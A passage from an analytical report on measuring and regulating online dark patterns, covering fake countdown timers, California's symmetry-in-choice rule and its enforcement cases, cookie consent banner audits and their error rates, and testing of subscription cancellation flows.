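CCS had already acted against the retailers Courts and PRISM+ in December 2025. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim, in *CCS' recent enforcement actions signal increased scrutiny of "dark patterns" in online retail* (2026), a customer who selected an iPad at Courts also found an Acer vacuum cleaner in the cart. Courts added items only during certain promotional periods, and a crawler that visited at any other time would have missed them, so repeat visits are useful for checking carts as well as timers. Seah reports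 that the investigation began with a consumer's complaint.

### How common false claims are

In one of several checks since the 2019 crawl, the Dutch regulator ACM used an automated tool and found hundreds of timers. In 41 cases, the deal continued after the timer ended, or a new timer started with an offer at least as good. Even if there were only 200 timers, about a fifth were misleading, half the rate in the 2019 crawl. Dutch shops may be more honest, or ACM may have been more cautious because it planned to confront the shops. ACM later reported that the shops had stopped using misleading timers.

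The European Commission coordinates sweeps, in which national authorities check many websites within a set period. In *Consumer protection* (2023), it reported fake countdown timers on 42 of 399 online shops (10.5%). Its latest figures, in *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026), cover 314 traders checked during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. Of these, 18% used pressure-selling techniques such as scarcity claims or timers, and more than half of those cases (more than 9% of all traders checked) were misleading.

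By comparison, the 2019 crawl found deceptive timers on 1.2% of its shops. The difference does not show that false urgency has spread, because the crawler saw at most five product pages per shop, whereas a person can look anywhere on a site. The 2026 sweep also took place when discounts were most common, and neither of the Commission's announcements describes how the authorities chose the traders or decided that a claim was fake. The sweeps are good evidence that the practice is still widespread among the shops that regulators look at, but only weak evidence about online shops in general.

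Academic crawls do not always test whether a message is true. For *Prevalence and User Perception of Dark Patterns* (2024), Sazid and Sakib saved pages from 715 Bangladeshi shopping and service websites, used the language model GPT-3 to pick out suspicious text, and checked the results by hand. They found dark patterns on 18.3% of the sites. This figure depends mainly on wording, so it cannot be compared with the sweeps' counts of fake claims. The 931 cases contained only 99 distinct texts, which suggests that many sites use the same messages.

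The timer rule also works outside shops. Stibbe's *Game over for dark patterns?*, a law firm's account of a Dutch fine against the games company Epic, describes a 24-hour countdown on items for sale that remained available afterwards. ACM considered this misleading, particularly because children fear missing out.

### True messages that still press the buyer

ACM permits timers but requires the deal to end when the timer does. Mathur and colleagues used a broader definition, which also covers the 236 timers they did not find deceptive. Checking the facts cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every observation and still differ over whether an accurate timer is acceptable.

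6pm displayed low-stock messages for nearly all its products. The messages could all be true, since a shoe shop may have only a few pairs left in any one size, but a message that appears on almost every page does little to help customers choose and still pressures them to buy. Judging whether this is manipulative would take evidence about how shoppers respond.

A shop can also satisfy the timer rule and still pressure customers just as much. It could end a real discount every evening and start a different one the next morning. Each timer would pass the 2019 test, but customers would see a countdown every day.

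## Parity rules for choices

When a service asks people to choose between options, a parity rule requires the option it disfavours to be as easy to find, understand and take as the one it favours. To apply the rule, an investigator follows both paths and records what the user has to do on each. This comparison can reveal pressure that involves no false claim, which checking the service's messages against the facts would miss.

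Comparing the paths for accepting and refusing doesn't require knowing what the designer intended or what users understood. It turns Mathur and colleagues' "asymmetric" attribute from a yes-or-no question into a set of measurements. The comparison suits consent requests, privacy settings and offers of extras, but it doesn't apply to honest countdown timers, which have no refusal path.

### Measuring the gap

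Call the option the service prefers F and the alternative A. Both paths start on the same screen and end when the choice takes effect. For each measure *i*, let *c* be the burden that an option puts on the user. The design has parity if

*cᵢ*(A) − *cᵢ*(F) ≤ *τᵢ* for every measure *i*

where *τ* is the largest gap the rule tolerates. A strict rule sets every *τ* to zero. The rule works in one direction only, so a service may make the alternative easier than the option it prefers.

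Suppose a food delivery app asks customers to let it sell their location history to advertisers. The screen has a large "Accept" button and a small grey link, "Manage options". To refuse, a customer taps the link, turns off a switch and taps "Save". Customers who accept get 50p off each order.

| Measure | What to record | Accepting | Refusing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Actions the user must take | 1 tap | 3 taps | 2 extra taps |
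| Time | Median time for test users told to choose this option | 2 seconds | 11 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Prominence | Area of the control on the first screen | 9,600 pixels | 1,920 pixels | "Accept" is 5 times as large |
| Wording | Whether the label names the choice | Yes | No | Only accepting has a name |
| Money | Price of an order | 50p less | Full price | 50p an order |

Replacing the link with a "Refuse" button of the same size and style as "Accept" would close every gap except the 50p.

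Checking each measure separately avoids having to weight them in a combined score, which would let a service make up for a slow refusal with a bigger button. A program can count taps exactly, but times vary between users, and a person has to judge the wording. The table's test for wording is crude, since a label such as "No, I prefer irrelevant adverts" passes by naming the choice but still shames the customer.

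### California's symmetry rule

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to stop businesses selling or sharing their personal information. Section 7004 of its regulations, in the version that took effect on 1 January 2026, contains a parity rule called "symmetry in choice" (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026). The path to a more privacy-protective option must not be "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to a less protective one. A business breaks the rule if the protective path is worse in any of these ways.

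The section gives five examples of choices that are not symmetrical:

- Opting out of the sale of personal information takes more steps than opting in.
- A request to sell someone's data offers only "Yes" and "Ask me later", which leaves no way to decline.
- A banner offers "Accept All" beside "More Information" or "Preferences", so that accepting takes one step and refusing takes more.
- The "yes" button is larger than the "no" button or has a more eye-catching colour.
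- A financial incentive programme is selected by default, or is more prominent than the choice not to join.

The delivery app would fail because of its single "Accept" button and that button's size. Its 50p discount might be allowed, because the regulations let businesses offer financial incentives if they give notice of them. California's symmetry rule covers only how a business presents the choice, including the steps, time and prominence of each option, and does not require the two options to cost the same.

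The count of steps for opting out starts when the consumer clicks the "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link and stops when the request is complete. It excludes the effort of finding the link, which a separate provision addresses by requiring the link to be about the same size and colour as the links next to it.

The rule applies only to privacy requests and to consent for using personal information, so it would not cover an airline that makes travel insurance hard to decline. An agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent, so a business that relied on such an agreement to sell data is treated as never having had permission.

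Section 7004 also defines a dark pattern as an interface with the effect of "substantially subverting or impairing" the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The business's intent is a factor but isn't decisive. If a business unintentionally creates an interface with this effect, learns of the effect and doesn't fix it, the interface is still a dark pattern.

### The Honda decision and its successors

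The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) on American Honda Motor applied the symmetry rule to the cookie controls on Honda's websites. Advertising cookies were on by default, and turning them off took two clicks, one on a switch and one on "Confirm My Choices". Visitors who came back afterwards could turn them on again with one click on "Allow All". The agency found that this one-click difference broke the rule and ordered Honda to add a "Reject All" button.

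Honda paid $632,500, but the agency attributed $382,500 of that to other conduct, such as demanding too much information from people who wanted to opt out. The remaining $250,000 presumably covers both the cookie tool and Honda's failure to produce contracts with advertising companies, but the order does not divide it between them. Honda neither admitted nor denied the findings, and because the case settled, no judge considered whether one extra click is enough to break the rule.

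Later California cases involved similar designs but rested on other rules. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2026) on Ford, customers who filled in an opt-out form then saw a page headed "One More Step!", which told them to click a link in an email. Ford treated the requests of people who didn't click as expired, and so kept selling or sharing the data of dozens of people who had asked it to stop. The agency fined Ford $375,703 under a provision that bars businesses from verifying a person's identity before honouring an opt-out, so it didn't need to compare Ford's opt-out path with any other.

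The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2026) on PlayOn, whose GoFan service sells tickets to school events, described a more extreme gap. Users could close PlayOn's tracking banner only by clicking "Agree". On phones, the banner covered the part of the screen used to redeem tickets, so people had to agree before they could get in. PlayOn paid $1.1 million for failing to offer an effective opt-out, ignoring browser signals to opt out of data sales, and giving inadequate notices.

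Law firms describe this case differently. Venable's *As Olympic Buzz Cools, CalPrivacy's Settlement with PlayOn Sports Signals Continued CCPA* (2026) points out that the agency did not call the banner a dark pattern or cite the lack of a symmetrical choice. Kelley Drye's *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights* calls the banner nearly identical to the regulation's "Accept All" example. Both descriptions are accurate. When a service offers no way to refuse, there is nothing to compare with the accept option, and penalising the missing option is simpler than arguing about symmetry.

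Whether an option is missing can also depend on where the user starts. The California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026) announced a $1.8 million settlement with the ride-hailing company Lyft over allegations that its mobile app gave customers no way to opt out of the sale of their data. Lyft must now offer an opt-out inside the app. Testing only the company's website could not have revealed this problem.

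### Parity in money

India's Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules require parity in cancellation charges. An online seller may not charge customers for cancelling a confirmed purchase unless it bears similar charges when it cancels an order itself. For example, a seller that charges customers ₹100 to cancel must also bear about ₹100 when it cancels. Manupatra's *Central Government notifies the new Consumer Protection Rules for e-commerce entities* (2020) dates the rules to 23 July 2020.

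This rule compares two parties taking the same action, whereas California's compares two options open to one person. The clause, as SCC Online reproduces it, leaves unclear whether "similar" means the same sum, the same share of the price or only the same kind of charge. According to a commentary on cancellation charges published by Mondaq, the rules were meant to clarify the subject but end up "muddying the waters".

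Equal charges can still produce unequal totals. Suppose customers cancel 1,000 orders a month and the marketplace cancels 10. At ₹100 each, customers pay ₹100,000 and the marketplace pays ₹1,000. Raising both charges to ₹500 would keep parity but make the difference five times as large. India's Consumer Protection Act limits such charges through a separate test, because it appears to treat a cancellation penalty wholly out of proportion to the seller's loss as part of an unfair contract. That test requires evidence of the loss, which an investigator can't get by comparing the two charges.

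### Equal buttons under a false statement

Suppose the delivery app drops the discount and redesigns its screen with two identical buttons, "Allow" and "Don't allow". Above them it states, "We use your location only to deliver your food", but the app sells the location history to advertisers. Every gap in the table is now zero, yet customers are likely to agree because they believe the false statement.

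Section 7004 covers this in a separate provision that prohibits misleading statements, omissions and confusing controls. One of its examples is a countdown clock used to urge people to consent before a discount runs out, when the discount has no real limit. To enforce the provision, someone has to establish whether the statement is true, as investigators do for urgency claims.

A button can mislead users by not doing what its label says. The vehicle maker Polaris offered a "Decline All" button that, according to California and Minnesota regulators, did not stop all sales and sharing of data. Benesch's *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026) reports that in one instance, clicking it triggered a Meta tracker. Fox Rothschild's *What Did CPPA Enforcements In November 2026 Require For Opt-Outs?* (2026) summarizes the lesson for businesses as "Decline must actually decline." A program that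 compared only the size and position of the buttons would have missed this problem.

In a subtler case, the cookie window on the sites of Dollar and Thrifty, two brands of the car rental company Hertz, showed advertising cookies as already off. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy's Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota's First)* (2026), the settings reverted to allowing them if a visitor closed the window with the "X" instead of clicking "Save Changes". A visitor who saw the switches already off had little reason to save anything. To catch such designs, a test has to follow the path until the choice takes effect, which may mean checking what the site sends to advertisers after the window closes.

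### Extra steps that protect the user

A parity rule can also flag a reasonable design. Keeping an account takes no effort, while deleting one often takes a click, a warning that the data will disappear and a second click to confirm. The service usually prefers that people stay, so the option it disfavours takes more steps. But the confirmation prevents people from deleting their photographs by accident, and an identity check stops a stranger from deleting them.

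Section 7004 of California's rules allows for exceptions in the Act and its regulations, which let a business verify a person's identity before deleting, correcting or disclosing data, but not before processing an opt-out. The agency explained in the Honda order that an impostor who deletes or obtains someone's data can do real harm, while one who stops a company selling that person's data does little or none. Ford's email step would therefore have been allowed for a deletion request, even with identical screens.

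An extra step is therefore easier to justify if it prevents harm to the user and is no more burdensome than necessary. Deciding whether a step meets these conditions takes judgement, which the test was supposed to avoid. One way to limit that judgement is to compare account deletion with another permanent action that the service has no reason to discourage. If an app asks for one confirmation before erasing an album and five before erasing an account, the value of the data might explain one extra confirmation, but all four would need a good explanation.

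### Two paths that are equally bad

A service can satisfy a parity rule by making the favoured path as hard as the other, which still favours whichever option applies by default. The delivery app could require a four-page form to opt out of data sales and the same form to opt back in. Parity would hold, but the app would lose very little, because it already sells its customers' data by default and few people would need the form to opt in.

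Honda's form for privacy requests required the same eight fields, including name, address, email and phone number, whether someone wanted to delete data or only to opt out. The agency objected even though the two requests were equally burdensome, because Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find a person in its records.

Parity rules therefore need to limit the total effort a choice takes, as well as the difference in effort between choices. Section 7004 limits total effort by prohibiting "unnecessary burden or friction", such as duplicate forms and needless waiting periods. The agency likewise ordered Ford to provide ways of opting out that "require minimal steps". Neither phrase sets a numerical limit. A detector could apply its own limit or compare the path with the shortest one at similar companies, although that comparison would fail if the whole industry used long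 forms.

### Who chooses the pair

The result also depends on which two paths the rule compares. Turning off advertising cookies on Honda's websites took two clicks, and at least three comparisons are possible:

| Path compared with turning cookies off | Clicks | Extra clicks to turn them off |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, since the cookies start on | 0 | 2 |
| Clicking "Allow All" after having opted out | 1 | 1 |
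| Opting in through an information page with its own confirmation (invented) | 2 | 0 |

The agency used the middle comparison. It cited the wording then in force, which compared opting out with opting back in afterwards. The current example instead counts the steps to opt in when a business offers a link to learn more about opting in. If that route takes two clicks, a two-click opt-out satisfies the example. Honda's tool might still break the general rule because of its one-click "Allow All" button, but it would be easier to defend.

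Almost any opt-out system would fail a test that compared opting out with doing nothing. A regulator in California cannot use that comparison, because the state generally allows businesses to sell adults' data until they object. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Youth Sports Media Company to Pay $1.10 Million Fine* (2026) notes that businesses need affirmative consent to sell the data of people aged 13 to 15. Parity therefore has a large gap as a test of fairness for opt-out systems. Because of the default effect, the starting setting may affect the outcome more than an extra click does, and a parity rule that starts counting after the default has taken effect ignores the default's influence.

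A parity rule also requires someone to decide which options are alternatives to each other. "Accept" and "Decline" answer the same question, but "Buy now" and leaving the shop don't, and shops aren't expected to display a "Don't buy" button of equal size. California avoids most of these disputes by specifying the pair to compare, the more privacy-protective option and the less protective one. A general detector isn't given a pair, so it would have to infer which option the service disfavours from the buttons' wording, as UIGuard does, or from which choice brings in money. Regulators could instead publish a list of pairs for each type of transaction, as they already do in effect for cookies and, in some places, for cancelling a subscription.

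### How large a gap matters

Because the agency tolerated no difference in the number of clicks, one extra click decided the Honda case. K&L Gates' *CPPA Announces Enforcement Action Against Automaker* (2025) calls the agency's interpretation "quite rigid". The law firm ZwillGen, which later represented PlayOn, objected that the extra click was there because Honda's tool described each type of cookie separately and let visitors refuse one while keeping another.

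The objection explains why the switches needed a confirmation, but it doesn't show that Honda had to choose between detail and symmetry. The agency ordered Honda to add a "Reject All" button beside "Allow All", which leaves the separate switches in place for anyone who wants them.

The argument against zero tolerance is stronger for prominence. A "Yes" button sized to fit its label is slightly wider than a "No" button, and a few pixels are unlikely to impair anyone's choice. Section 7004's examples set no threshold for size or colour, while its definition of a dark pattern requires a substantial effect. The regulation doesn't fully reconcile the two. Under its text, a method that breaks the symmetry rule "may be" a dark pattern, but the illustrative examples are dark patterns.

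India is less strict about prominence. The 2023 guidelines from its Central Consumer Protection Authority define a dark pattern partly by whether it misleads or tricks users and amounts to a misleading advertisement, an unfair trade practice or a violation of consumer rights. According to a Mondaq article on the guidelines, a design is not a dark pattern merely because it makes one option more prominent. The larger "Accept" button that fails in California could therefore be lawful in India unless something else on the screen misled users. A detector that measures only button size would need different thresholds or labels in each place.

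An A/B test, which shows different versions of a design to random groups, could replace these guesses with evidence. The agency required Honda to have a designer evaluate its request methods with this kind of user testing. For the delivery app, the test would compare refusal rates when refusing takes one tap and when it takes three.

Detecting small effects takes many people. If 40% refuse in the equal version, a test with the usual statistical settings (a 5% significance level and 80% power) needs about 9,300 people per version to detect a drop to 38%. The company behind a large app can easily recruit that many, but an outside researcher usually can't alter the app. With millions of users, almost any difference is statistically significant, so somebody still has to decide whether a drop of two percentage points is substantial. A rule that counts clicks doesn't require that decision, because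 every extra click is too many.

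## Auditing cookie consent banners

A consent banner asks visitors for permission to set cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser. Some cookies remember what is in a shopping basket or keep a customer logged in, while others let advertisers recognise the same person across many sites. Researchers have probably audited these banners more than any other interface. One reason is that a program can check some of European law's requirements for consent, such as the rule that refusing must be as easy as accepting. The other is that a browser can record every cookie set after a click, so an auditor can compare what the visitor chose with what the site did.

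### What counts as consent

Two EU laws govern cookie consent. The ePrivacy Directive requires a website to obtain consent before it stores or reads information on a visitor's device, unless it strictly needs that information for a service the visitor requested. A cookie that remembers a shopping basket is exempt, but one that targets adverts is not. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action.

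*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the GDPR requires of a consent banner. The site must wait for an answer before setting cookies that need consent, and scrolling or continuing to browse does not count as an answer. Visitors must be able to consent to each purpose separately, so a banner may offer an "Accept all" button only in addition to the separate choices. In the Planet49 case of October 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent under either the GDPR or the law before 2018, because the visitor has to untick it to refuse.

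The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Some regulators have extended this to refusing consent, mainly by arguing that consent is not freely given if refusing takes more effort. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and a taskforce of European regulators take this view, but Italy's authority does not. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Italian guidance that a visitor's first action on a site may be to give consent but never to refuse it. A missing "Reject" button on the first screen is therefore stronger evidence of a breach in France than in Italy.

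### One audit, step by step

Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, sent a crawler from German internet addresses to 97,090 websites popular in 15 European countries. For each site it went through five steps:

1. **Find the banner.** The crawler compares the page with a crowd-sourced list that ad blockers use to hide banners, and also looks for elements that sit on top of the rest of the page. It keeps a candidate only if the word "cookie" appears in a sentence with a verb, which rules out a footer link labelled "Cookie policy".
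2. **Identify the buttons.** A BERT model, which the team trained on 2,353 hand-labelled texts from buttons and links, sorts each one into accept, reject, close, save, settings or other. The crawler opens settings screens too. If a supposed "accept" or "reject" button does not make the banner disappear, the crawler drops the label.
3. **Make each choice separately.** The crawler accepts, rejects, closes the banner, saves the default settings or does nothing, starting afresh each time, because a site that remembers an earlier answer won't ask again. After each choice it visits other pages on the site, since some cookies appear only there.
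4. **Classify the cookies.** A program called CookieBlock predicts the purpose of each cookie from features such as its name and expiry date. The team merged the purposes into two groups, one for necessary and functional cookies and one for analytics and advertising.
5. **Compare the cookies with the choice.** Analytics or advertising cookies that arrive after a refusal, or before any answer, count as a potential violation. A second BERT model checks whether the banner mentions these purposes at all.

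The fifth step can expose a refusal button that does not do what its label promises, like the "Decline All" button at Polaris.

A site counted as tracking only if it set at least two analytics or advertising cookies. In a test on labelled data, this rule raised precision from 96.6% to 98.7% and lowered recall from 98.4% to 91.8%. This trade-off suits an audit meant to establish a minimum number of offenders.

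### The early audits

Nouwens and colleagues examined only the banners. In September 2019 they collected the banner designs from 680 of the 10,000 most visited UK websites, all using one of five consent management platforms, companies that supply ready-made banners. They set three minimum conditions: consent had to require an affirmative act, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could start ticked.

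Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. About a third treated scrolling, simply visiting the site, or something similar as consent. More than half had pre-ticked boxes, and only 12.6% let visitors refuse everything in as few clicks as it took to accept. The sites that listed their advertising and tracking partners named a median of 315.

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) audits banners that use an advertising industry standard for passing on consent. Under this standard, the banner saves the visitor's answer in the browser as a "consent string", which lists the purposes and companies the visitor approved and can be read by advertisers on the page. The researchers crawled 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 with such banners. On 141 of them, the string recorded consent before the visitor had done anything. The researchers then tested 560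 sites more closely, partly by hand. Of these, 38 offered no way to refuse, 236 selected some options in advance, and 27 recorded full consent after the visitor had refused. At least one of these four faults appeared on 54% of the 560 sites.

Matte and colleagues found that banners rarely recorded consent after a refusal, doing so in about 5% of cases. Bouhoula and colleagues later checked banners built on the same standard and found tracking cookies after a refusal on 81.9% of the sites with a reject button. These results are compatible because the first study tested whether the banner recorded the refusal correctly, and the second tested whether the site acted on it.

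### How much the design changes the answer

Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into the sites they normally visited. Participants saw each of eight designs four times. Taking the "Reject all" button off the first screen raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although a "more options" link remained. Listing purposes or companies on the first screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Among people who answered, a strip across the page and a box that blocked the page had the same acceptance rate, but people ignored the strip 3.6 times as often.

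The large effect of a single missing button is consistent with another finding, that 93.1% of interactions never went beyond the first screen. It also suggests that one additional screen can change many decisions, which is relevant to the dispute over Honda's extra click. But the sample was small and mostly students, with an average age of about 26, recruited through a personal network and a university mailing list. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

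Utz and colleagues found an even larger effect from preselection. Acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already selected, as Nouwens and colleagues report. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, reports that these experiments involved more than 80,000 users and that highlighting, a simple yes-or-no choice and a position at the lower left of the screen also had relatively strong effects. The Planet49 ruling thus prohibits preselection, which may be the most powerful of these designs.

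### Larger and newer audits

Bouhoula and colleagues managed to crawl 85,443 sites and found at least one potential violation on 72.2% of them. They also checked 500 random sites by hand to measure how often the crawler was right:

| Finding | Share of sites | Sites where it could apply | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking cookies but no banner | 32.0% | 64,828 | 78.1% | 94.3% |
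| "Accept" button but no "Reject" | 56.7% | 33,431 | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| Tracking cookies before any choice | 73.4% | 48,843 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| Tracking cookies after refusal | 65.4% | 16,231 | 90.7% | 62.8% |
| Tracking cookies after closing the banner | 77.5% | 4,974 | 94.7% | 58.1% |
| Accept and refuse buttons styled differently | 67.7% | 16,122 | 100% | 72.0% |

The crawler flagged 10,615 sites, but its recall for ignored refusals was low, so the real number is higher. In the hand check, 78 of the 500 sites ignored a refusal. At that rate, about 15,000 sites on the full list would do so.

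Popular sites were more likely than the least popular ones to show a consent banner, but also more likely to track visitors who had rejected tracking. Among the 1,000 most visited sites in each country, 24.4% of those that tracked visitors had no banner, compared with 55.8% among the least popular sites tested. Of the popular sites with a reject button, 70.1% tracked people who had used it, compared with 57.2% of the least popular. A regulator who checked only the banners and their buttons would wrongly conclude that the popular sites behaved better.

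Rossi and Parkin give Bouhoula and colleagues' crawler and DarkDialogs, another tool for cookie banners, as examples of detectors that support legal analysis as well as label designs. Bouhoula and colleagues warn that a regulator would have to check the crawler's output by hand before basing a fine on it.

In *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) checked cookies individually. Their tool opened the settings menus on 1,793 popular websites, rejected cookies and looked for any that the sites still used. It also flagged undeclared cookies, which visitors cannot refuse because the menu does not list them. Between 96% and 98% of the sites had at least one violation, depending on which of eight regions the tool visited from.

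In the most recent audit, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (May 2026), Clarke and Mehrnezhad tried to visit 3,000 websites from the UK, reached 2,061 and found banners on 1,058. Two-thirds of the banners had a direct "Reject" button. Half passed the researchers' test, which required a direct refusal option at least as prominent as "Accept".

The crawler also counted requests to known trackers. Sites with a banner sent an average of 43 before any choice, 219 after the visitor accepted and 45 after the visitor refused. Refusing therefore prevents most of the extra tracking but does not undo what starts before the visitor answers. Of the 602 sites where the crawler could refuse, 62% sent more requests after refusal than before any choice. Some of these increases are probably due to chance, because a page's adverts vary between visits and 109 of the sites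 sent fewer requests after refusal.

Unlike other large audits, Clarke and Mehrnezhad's also tested every site with a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud to blind users. The screen reader could read 95% of the banners, but it announced only 39% as soon as the page loaded, and only 42% had descriptive button labels. Buttons of equal size and colour don't offer an equal choice to someone who hears them as unlabelled controls, or who reaches the banner only after listening to the rest of the page.

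The headline figures from these audits look contradictory until one compares what each tested:

| Audit | Sites | What it tested | Sites with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 680 | Three features of the banner | 88% |
| Matte and colleagues | 560 | The banner and the stored consent string | 54% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | 85,443 | The banner, its stated purposes and the cookies | 72% |
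| Tang and colleagues | 1,793 | Each cookie against the menu and the choice | 96–98% |
| Clarke and Mehrnezhad | 1,058 | The buttons offered and their prominence | 50% |

Tang and colleagues have the highest figure partly because one stray cookie is enough to fail a site. They also count undeclared cookies, whereas Bouhoula and colleagues left out tests of that kind because privacy law does not require a site to list every cookie. Clarke and Mehrnezhad have the lowest because they judged only what was on the screen. (They attribute a rate of 90.2% to the 2024 audit, but the figure in that paper is 72.2%.)

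### Where the audits go wrong

In *Cookiescanner*, Gundelach and Herrmann (2023) labelled 1,000 websites by hand to compare ways of finding banners. Lists of known banners raised the fewest false alarms, but searching for keywords found more banners. Banners the crawler missed caused most of the false reports of "tracking cookies but no banner" in the 2024 audit. Allowing for these errors lowers the rate of that violation from 32% to 25%.

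Audits can also go wrong by assuming that every site needs a banner. Clarke and Mehrnezhad included the 1,003 sites without one in their table of violations, although they acknowledged that some may use only essential cookies or fall outside UK law. The most common number of tracker requests on these sites was zero. Their crawler also failed to load 939 sites, and a later check suggested that at least 157 of these failures were avoidable, for example because the crawler never tried adding "www." to an address.

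The 2024 audit covered eleven languages and used machine translation for all but English. It excluded Greek because the software translated the Greek for "Accept all cookies" as "Cookie policy". Button labels are hard to translate because they are so short, and one mistake can make an ordinary banner appear to have no accept or refuse option.

**Misclassified cookies.** A cookie's name and expiry date suggest its purpose but don't prove it. In the hand check, four of the five false alarms about sites ignoring refusals came from sites whose cookies were listed as harmless in public databases. Those databases are biased towards classifying cookies as necessary, so some of the four alarms may have been correct.

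Since February 2026, UK law has allowed sites to set certain analytics cookies without consent if they inform visitors and let them opt out. A classifier that puts analytics and advertising cookies in one group, as the 2024 audit did, would now flag some lawful UK sites.

Network traffic is ambiguous too. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), websites commonly send ordinary requests to advertising companies with a flag showing that the user opted out, and leave it to the companies to discard the data. An auditor can see the request and the flag but not what the recipient does with them.

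The 2024 audit by Bouhoula and colleagues found that the accept and refuse options were styled differently on 67.7% of the banners it compared. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found "Accept" emphasised on 184 of the 712 banners with a direct reject button, or 26%. The audits covered different sites three years apart, and they also used different definitions. Bouhoula and colleagues counted any clear mismatch in colour, and any smaller or lighter text on the refusal, and assumed that a mismatch favoured "Accept". Clarke and Mehrnezhad checked which button stood out. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) describes a more direct measure, an image model that estimates how strongly each button attracts attention.

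Many consent platforms use a visitor's location to show a banner designed for the local law. Tang and colleagues found that the same websites set almost 12 more cookies on average for a visitor in the United States than for one in the EU. When Dimova and colleagues crawled 500 European sites from both places, they detected 74% of the banners from an EU address and 65% from a US one. An audit of European compliance therefore needs to run from Europe.

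**Language models as auditors.** BERT worked well in the 2024 audit because its task, labelling short texts, was narrow. A general-purpose model that operates a browser might not need separate training, but auditors would have to check that it clicks what the audit requires. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) describes tests of web agents built on three models, each run ten times on a page blocked by a consent banner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted every time, and GPT-4o accepted eight times. None of them opened the detailed settings, where the option to deny everything was. These agents were not carrying out an audit, and newer models may behave differently, but an auditing program that accepted when it was supposed to refuse would record cookies set after acceptance as if they had been set after refusal.

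### Fines and their effect

The CNIL fined Amazon €35 million, partly for processing personal data without prior notice. In December 2021 it sanctioned Google and Facebook because visitors could accept cookies with one button but had to go into the settings to refuse them. Google, which was fined €150 million, then redesigned its banner across the EU, and Facebook's owner, Meta, made similar changes outside France.

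Dimova and colleagues searched a public database of decisions by European regulators for cases with the word "cookie" in their summaries. France had imposed €645 million in penalties in 43 cases, an average of about €15 million, and Spain had imposed €37 million in 74 cases, an average of about €500,000. The totals may include penalties that were mainly for something else, because the search matched any summary containing the word.

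To test whether enforcement works, one study replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries, dating from September 2018 to September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. The replay captured only about half of the banners that a manual check found, so the increase is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

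Reject buttons were more common in countries with more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42), and the correlation with published regulator guidance was stronger (0.62). In France, the share of sites with a reject button rose after the Google decision and again after Google announced its redesign. However, the French figures come from only 81 websites, and the share rose across the whole sample in 2022. Slovakia reached 42.7% by 2024 with no recorded cases or guidance. A CNIL employee also co-wrote the paper, which may bias it towards crediting regulators. The evidence suggests that fines and guidance help, but it doesn't show how much of the rise they caused.

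Direct pressure on website owners also appears to work. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb filed complaints about 500 sites using banners from OneTrust, a large consent platform, and by August 42% of them had fixed the problems. Platforms seem to have done less on their own. In 2024, 55% of banners from Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 13% of those from Cookies Consent and 27% of banners with no known platform. Each platform lets its customers change the design, so an auditor can't tell from the platform's name whether a banner is lawful.

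### Proposals to change the rules

Dimova and colleagues favour replacing much of this variety with a consent signal that a browser could send on its user's behalf. They think Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, still a proposal when they wrote in June 2026, could make such a signal a legal requirement. A voluntary signal, Global Privacy Control, already exists, but websites have not widely adopted it.

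In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban interface designs that deceive or manipulate consumers. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that a companion directive would amend the ePrivacy Directive. The changes the article describes would leave the cookie consent rules as they are and concern the information that sellers give before small purchases and the right to cancel subscriptions. Both texts still have to pass the European Parliament and the Council.

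A mandatory browser signal would make audits easier. The crawler could send a refusal with every visit and would no longer have to find a banner, translate it or guess which button refuses consent. It would still have to work out what each cookie is for.

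## Testing sign-up and cancellation flows

Most consent banners take only a few clicks to deal with, but ending a subscription can take much longer. The designs that keep customers paying often depend on the order in which people see things, so a tester has to go through the whole flow, the sequence of screens needed to complete a task, as a paying customer would.

### Patterns spread over several screens

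The florist Proflowers added a $2.99 "Care & Handling" charge on the last page of its checkout, one of the hidden costs Mathur and colleagues found in 2019. That page stated the charge plainly, so a detector that checked only that page would miss the dark pattern. Detecting it requires comparing the total with the price shown several screens earlier.

Cancellation flows, like sign-up flows, can be manipulative even when each screen looks reasonable. A settings page without a "cancel" link looks like any other settings page, and the missing link matters only to a customer who has already looked everywhere else. A single discount offer may even be welcome to someone who is leaving, but three in a row wear people down.

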